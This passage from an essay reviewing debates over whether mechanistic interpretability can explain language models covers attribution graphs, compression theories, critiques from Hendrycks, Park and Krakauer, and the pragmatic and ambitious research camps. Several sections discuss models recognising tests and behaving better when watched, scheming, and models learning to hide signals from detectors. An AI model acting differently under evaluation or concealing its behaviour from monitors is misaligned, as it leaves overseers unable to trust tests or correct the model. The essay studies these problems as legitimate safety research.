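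Attribution graphs do a good deal of decomposition and localisation. The replacement model is an attempt at recomposition, but it matches the 18-layer model only 50% of the time, which shows how difficult that step is. The graphs include error terms to account for the difference between the two models.

Kästner and Crook accept that the coordinated research they want may take much more time and labour than developing individual methods. Ari Holtzman and colleagues want researchers to begin by classifying a language model's behaviours, then use the categories to guide the search for mechanisms. A researcher who starts from individual prompts instead could trace thousands of them without knowing which ones represent something general.

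Lindsey and colleagues prefer to start with as few assumptions as possible. They argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. They cite several results that surprised them, though they had not recorded their predictions in advance. They regard methods that start from a hypothesis as complementary to their own.

Their own findings show how a classification of behaviours could mislead. It would probably separate sums from academic citations, although the same feature contributes to both. It might also group chocolate recipes with self-referential poems as ways of pleasing a reward model, although the chocolate depends much more on a separate route. A classification would still be a useful starting point if researchers revised it whenever they found mechanisms that cut across its categories.

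### A parts list or a theory?

Kelly is more doubtful that research on circuits will lead to an account of the whole. He compares a complete catalogue of circuits to a complete list of an engine's parts, which would not explain how the engine works. In his view, current descriptions of language models fall into three groups, and each leaves out something essential:

| Picture of the model | What it describes | What is missing |
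|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | The training objective and how well the model meets it | The internal structures that training produces |
| Collection of circuits | The mechanisms behind particular behaviours | How these mechanisms combine |
| Quasi-cognitive system | Behaviour that resembles reasoning | The mechanisms, and why abilities fail when the wording of a task changes |

Kelly regards these pictures as fragments of the question that cybernetics asked about complex systems, although he does not claim that they all descend directly from it. He thinks the missing theory belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, broadly understood, where it would connect the training objective, the internal organisation and the behaviour. It would have to explain:

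- why predicting text produces such a rich set of internal representations;
- how local mechanisms combine into general behaviour;
- when a representation affects the output, and how;
- why some structures appear suddenly during training.

Attribution graphs record connections as well as parts, so comparing them to a parts list is a little unfair. But each graph's connections apply to only one prompt, and attempts to find more general connections have worked mainly in narrow areas such as addition. Kelly's second requirement is therefore still largely unmet, and he is right to treat it as a central problem.

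Kelly proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", which compress the concepts and relationships that language expresses as well as the text itself. He presents this as a candidate category rather than a finished theory, and says that it only partly meets the first three requirements and does not adequately address the fourth. His paper is a preprint, posted in May 2026 and submitted to the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

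It is difficult to say what the proposal predicts, because describing a language model as a compressor of text adds nothing to the training objective. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits. Training reduces this same quantity, apart from the choice of units.

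Kelly distinguishes representational compression from ordinary compression because of this equivalence. But he gives no way to measure how much representational structure a model has compressed. His main theoretical support is Ashby's law of requisite variety, and he accepts that the law does not determine which representations will form. His proposal therefore cannot be used to identify which features should be active in a given text, or to predict the effect of suppressing them.

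One testable reading of the proposal is that a network can predict its data well only if it represents the structure that produced them. Some evidence on world models counts against this, since some networks predicted taxi routes well without a coherent street map. Kelly could reply that his claim concerns large models trained on varied text, not small networks trained on one kind of journey. He would then need to specify how large the model and how varied the text must be, and what a model that meets those conditions should contain.

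Kelly compares his project to the work of Sadi Carnot, who analysed heat engines before physicists had a molecular theory of heat. The comparison sets a high standard, because Carnot concluded that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works, a result engineers could apply without knowing anything about molecules. The consequences Kelly draws are mostly about how to treat a model's output. He argues that a generated claim can have the form of knowledge without the usual connection to evidence, so people who check it should consider how well the training data covered the subject. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on a theory of the model's internals.

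### Several mechanisms at once

Language models often use several mechanisms to produce one answer, which is a further difficulty for any single account. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz emphasise how many dissimilar mechanisms run in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they examined. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one mechanism went through "Texas" and another went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

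The clearest case is how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated that the total was near 92, and another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described the method that children learn at school, which the model had not used.

Parallel routes do not necessarily rule out a compact account. When the model adds, each route has its own job, and researchers could disrupt one while leaving the other mostly intact, so addition is close to being nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the answer was 91, but adding 6 to 6 would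 have given a last digit of 2, so even here the simple description was not completely reliable.

The chocolate example is harder to describe compactly, because both routes push the model towards the same answer and neither has a distinct function. An account of the model would have to specify which routes a prompt will activate, how strong each will be and how their effects combine. Researchers could test such an account by predicting the balance between routes for new prompts before tracing them.

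## Are neural networks too complex for such theories?

Better methods may solve the problems of error terms and parallel routes. But some critics think the difficulty is permanent, because large networks resemble weather systems, ecosystems and brains, which scientists rarely explain part by part. Not all of these critics' arguments count against mid-level theories.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

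In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue roughly as follows:

1. A model's abilities depend on its weights, which fill terabytes in the most advanced models.
2. An explanation that people can grasp and work with has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.
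4. An explanation that captures only the main patterns leaves out the edge cases, which is often where the risks are.

They conclude that researchers should start from high-level properties, as meteorologists do, instead of working up from neurons and circuits.

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, but the second premise makes the gap look larger than it needs to be, because people can use a theory without holding all of it in mind. Biologists' knowledge of the cell fills many books, and they look up what they need. A thousand one-megabyte books would total a gigabyte, which is still only a thousandth of a terabyte.

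The third premise is true of some small networks. The circle method for modular addition takes about a paragraph to describe, and a few lines of code based on it could replace the network. But the premise applies only to explanations that reproduce everything a model does. A theory of how a language model handles grammatical agreement need not include the model's knowledge of history, so it could be short without making the model unnecessary.

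The point about edge cases is more serious, because a theory can be accurate overall and still often fail on them. Suppose a theory predicts whether a chat model will refuse a request, and is right about 99.9% of a million requests, 2,000 of which are jailbreaks. If its 1,000 errors are spread evenly, it is wrong about only two of the jailbreaks, but if all the errors are among the jailbreaks, it is wrong about half of them.

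The same problem affects top-down approaches. *Interpretability through two lenses* proposes looking for simple laws of language models, like those of thermodynamics. A commenter objects that a one-sentence rhyme can sometimes jailbreak an advanced model, and that a single variable averaged over millions of weights would not reveal this. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, but a direction for honesty also leaves out most of what happens in the network.

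One partial remedy is for a theory to include some indication of where it does not apply. Attribution graphs do this crudely with their error terms, and a person could check the cases where those terms are large. The precision a theory needs also depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a rough attempt at steering.

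Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study a network's organisation instead of its individual components. The finding is also mildly encouraging for mid-level theories, because behaviour that survives the loss of a layer cannot depend on every detail of that layer.

Their argument is therefore strong against the idea that one person could grasp a complete account of a large model, but much weaker against a theory that covers some behaviours and has clear limits.

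### A poor record?

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Besides the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, their examples include:

- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a decision, but which barely changed in one study when researchers gave some of the network's layers random values;
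- a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset;
- a months-long study of a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which the components that researchers had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

These cases show why it is important to test explanations on random networks and new inputs. Some explanations pass both tests, such as the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board internally.

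*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, replies that interpretability has already led to practical improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method of attributing decisions to parts of an image. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers, and causal abstraction improved steering. These examples answer the claim that interpretability has had no practical benefits, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can explain a large model, since an engineer can benefit from one good observation without a theory of the whole model.

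### Shortcuts and simulations

A system is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut for finding its result without carrying out every step. Suppose we start with a whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 26, we reach 1 after 10 steps, and from 28 after 18 steps, but from 27 it takes 111. Nobody has found a general formula for the number of steps, so we have to carry them out. In contrast, astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without working through every moment in between.

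Park, in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), uses this idea against fine-grained interpretability:

1. An advanced AI system that interacts with its environment will plausibly be computationally irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be.
2. The most efficient way to predict the detailed behaviour of an irreducible system is to run it in exactly the same environment.
3. Access to the system's internals does not provide a way round this.

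Park therefore doubts that tracing circuits will reliably predict what such a system does in new situations. For the first premise, Park relies on a study of ecosystems by Beckage and colleagues, who attribute irreducibility to the complexity of ecological communities, the ability of organisms to create new conditions, and the difficulty of saying in advance which features of an environment will matter. All three could apply to AI agents, but this is only an analogy.

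Park's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within about a year, and Park attributes its failure to the brain's irreducibility. But the critics Park quotes called the project premature, and the immediate controversy was about the decision to sideline research on thought and behaviour. Both are reasons to doubt the project whether or not the brain is irreducible.

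Park accepts that coarse-grained models can make reliable predictions, but usually only about a few things. Ecologists may be able to predict the overall mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. Evolutionary theory predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have about equal numbers of male and female offspring, but such precise predictions are rare. The arithmetic example still allows a precise prediction, because an even number always follows an odd one.

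The first commenter on Park's post replied that details of a system's internals might support coarse predictions about its behaviour. We cannot predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still being tested, and discover that changing the result makes the AI behave very differently. Park agreed that coarse-grained interpretability was not hopeless, but remained somewhat pessimistic.

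The commenter's reply seems right about single networks. Running a language model on one prompt takes little compute, so nobody needs a theory to predict its output faster. A theory is useful if it covers many prompts at once or predicts the effect of a change. Researchers have developed such theories on a small scale, for planned rhymes and the Othello board.

Park's argument is stronger for agents that act over long periods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a model may not explain a system that combines it with tools or other models, just as analyzing one bird may not explain a flock. A feature inside the model might only point to a process elsewhere in the system.

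### When is a summary genuine?

Krakauer and colleagues require claims of emergence to meet the screening-off condition, but they do not argue that theories of language models are impossible. They call gases "knowledge-out" systems and language models "knowledge-in" systems, because a language model's structure comes from its training data. A knowledge-in system may have no variables that meet the condition. Its outputs alone can't show whether it does, so researchers have to look inside it.

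Researchers often use "emergence" to mean something else, such as a sudden improvement as models get larger. In one well-known example, models were tested on adding three-digit numbers. The last column shows what accuracy on each digit would produce the same results, if every answer had three digits and the model got each one right or wrong independently:

| Weights | Correct answers | Accuracy per digit |
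|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The largest model has about 13 times as many weights as the middle one, so the last column shows steady progress with no obvious jump. One study found that some other apparent jumps also disappeared under a smoother measure, though later work has questioned how often this happens. Even a real jump would not identify any variable inside the model.

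Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for internal world models more interesting but still incomplete. They object that there is only weak evidence that Othello-GPT's internal board causes its predictions. This seems too harsh, since editing the board changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. Their other objection, that the board may amount to a large "bag of heuristics", is harder to dismiss, because late in the game the network sometimes computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board.

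They are more impressed by unpublished work on an image-type network, in which a qualitative change in the structure of the weights coincided with a change in how performance varied with size. This is closer to their standard because it links improved performance to an internal reorganisation.

Some evidence from language models suggests that compact summaries will be hard to find. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who concluded that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in relatively simple contexts. The later workspace experiments were more encouraging, because for some multi-step questions a small part of the activations nearly screened off the rest.

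Human psychology shows that a knowledge-in system can have a useful high-level theory. We often predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about their neurons. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans developed a similar pattern of neural activity while learning a task by trial and error. Verbal instructions could produce the same pattern in humans within minutes. A description of what someone understands can therefore predict a change in their brain. These examples don't establish whether language models have equally useful variables.

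### Alien concepts

Even if a network has a compact set of variables, people might not be able to understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a machine uses it but nobody can translate it into human terms. If a model's important concepts were mostly alien, interpretability could not explain much.

Their principle of explanatory optimism states that this is not the case. It applies to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define, and has two versions:

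- strong: people can understand everything that is important for the intelligence's behaviour;
- weak: people can understand most of its important behaviour.

The strong version allows people plenty of time to understand, as well as good explanations and tools such as external memory. Some unfamiliar concepts have already turned out to be understandable. Few people would think of adding numbers by rotating points on a circle, but the method is easy to follow once someone explains it.

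Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle, but ask other researchers to formalise it and then try to prove or refute it. They compare it to the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison gives only limited support, because simulating a system is not the same as understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could calculate a language model's output by hand and still have no idea why the model gave that answer.

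The weak version also does not answer the objection about edge cases, since a theory that covers "most" behaviour could leave out the rare failures that matter for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" might refer to the amount of variation explained, but this could be misleading. For example, the J-space accounts for only a small part of the variation in Claude's activations but matters a lot for some kinds of reasoning.

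Simon, Kunin and colleagues defend their mathematical theory of training against similar doubts:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Researchers have tried for decades without success | Large networks are recent, more people now study them, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop |
| Language models are too complicated | A theory of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole |
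| AI will understand itself before we do | Theory is already useful, and human oversight of AI would benefit from a theory that people can follow |

They also argue that if many different networks behave alike, the explanation should depend mainly on what those networks have in common, and so should be simpler than a description of any one of them. This is a good reason to expect simple theories of shared behaviour, but it gives less reason to expect simple theories of failures peculiar to one model. The argument also assumes that the networks share mechanisms, and the evidence for that is mixed.

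### Pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers have stopped waiting for an answer to these questions. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it was disappointed by the progress of such ambitious work, including its own. It adds that models had become much more interesting to study because they now showed behaviours such as recognising when they were being tested.

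The team wants each project to have a "North Star", meaning an important goal for making advanced AI safe, and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or steering.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the same case to argue for testing methods on objective tasks.

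This result did not require a full account of Sonnet 4.5. But the steering vector only partly solved the problem, so the model might misbehave at a rate other than 8% if it never suspected a test.

Nanda had already become less ambitious by July 2025. The summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to help, if researchers combine it with other techniques. How much it would help depends on which concepts are missing. Suppose a tool can detect nine concepts out of ten, and detects each of those nine 90% of the time. If a model uses one of them five times, the tool will miss it every time in only 1 case in 100,000, but it will never detect the tenth concept, however often the model uses it.

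The DeepMind team still calls reverse engineering one bet among several, but lists serious obstacles. One is self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers have removed. The removed component can then look unimportant even though the model normally uses it. Long conversations and the use of external tools also complicate the behaviour that researchers need to explain.

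Proxy tasks have their own risks. The team warns that a lie detector could score well on a test by catching explicit statements such as "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people strategically. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows proxy tasks that measure understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the effect of an intervention. A good mid-level theory would help researchers do well on these tasks, so the pragmatic programme does not exclude such theories.

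Critics worry that the pragmatic approach to interpretability will discourage such theories in practice. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods are always judged against simpler methods that ignore internals, the research that survives will be whatever improves the score rather than whatever produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. This is a reason to fund some research without an immediate use, but it does not help identify which research will eventually prove useful.

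### Ambitious interpretability

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. Two models might behave identically even though only one is scheming, and knowing their mechanisms could show which. Understanding why a safety method works should also make it easier to tell whether it will work on future models.

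Gao thinks the goal is specific enough to measure. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values that its explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers currently have to use weaker ones.

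There has been some progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes sentences like the one about Anna, Ben and the key. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models whose weights are mostly zero instead of explaining an existing model. Neurons chosen at random from these models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao hopes that better methods could produce an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

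One commenter considers full understanding unattainable because the world is very detailed and AI systems absorb more of that detail than a person can hold in mind. The problem remains even if researchers answer one question at a time, since to be certain that a model is not deceiving anyone, they would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter also asks why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable.

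Another commenter gives the practical answer that a model trained to avoid triggering a detector may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Someone who understood why the behaviour occurred could try to correct the cause. A third commenter raises the possibility that researchers could find a good local theory of a model for every small set of inputs without ever finding a general theory that covers all of them.

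Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that an "MRI for AI" could exist within five to ten years. This scan would be likely to reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, and many other problems. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Such a scan would not require understanding everything in a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the comparison to support their own approach, since an MRI scan measures blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron. But Amodei expects to develop this kind of scan for models by finding many more features and circuits. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain at least a billion concepts. On those figures, researchers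 had found at most about 3% of the concepts.

The programmes therefore have different standards for success:

| | What would count as success | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | Solving important safety problems, even with partial understanding | Results on proxy tasks, compared with simpler methods |
| Gao | Fully understanding a network | Stricter tests of features and circuits |
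| Amodei | A scan that finds most problems in an advanced model | Finding faults, including ones that other researchers have planted |

### The two camps in 2026

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability as recently split into an ambitious camp and a pragmatic one. Both kinds of work have continued. The workspace experiments on Claude had features of both, because they used a fairly simple tool to test a broad theory. In those experiments, Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse after researchers removed its internal signs that a scenario was fictional, a result much like the DeepMind team's main example.

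Full understanding is still far off. In January 2026, a post introduced AlgZoo, a set of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights. Some researchers hope that ideas from physics will help, and June saw the release of a report on a workshop about statistical physics for ambitious interpretability.

Anthropic's 2027 target is now close. In 2025, Amodei described an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a problem into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the exercise involved only one type of problem, and the investigators knew there was something to find. In the workspace experiments, the researchers examined particular behaviours they had chosen and did not estimate what share of a model's problems their tools would detect.
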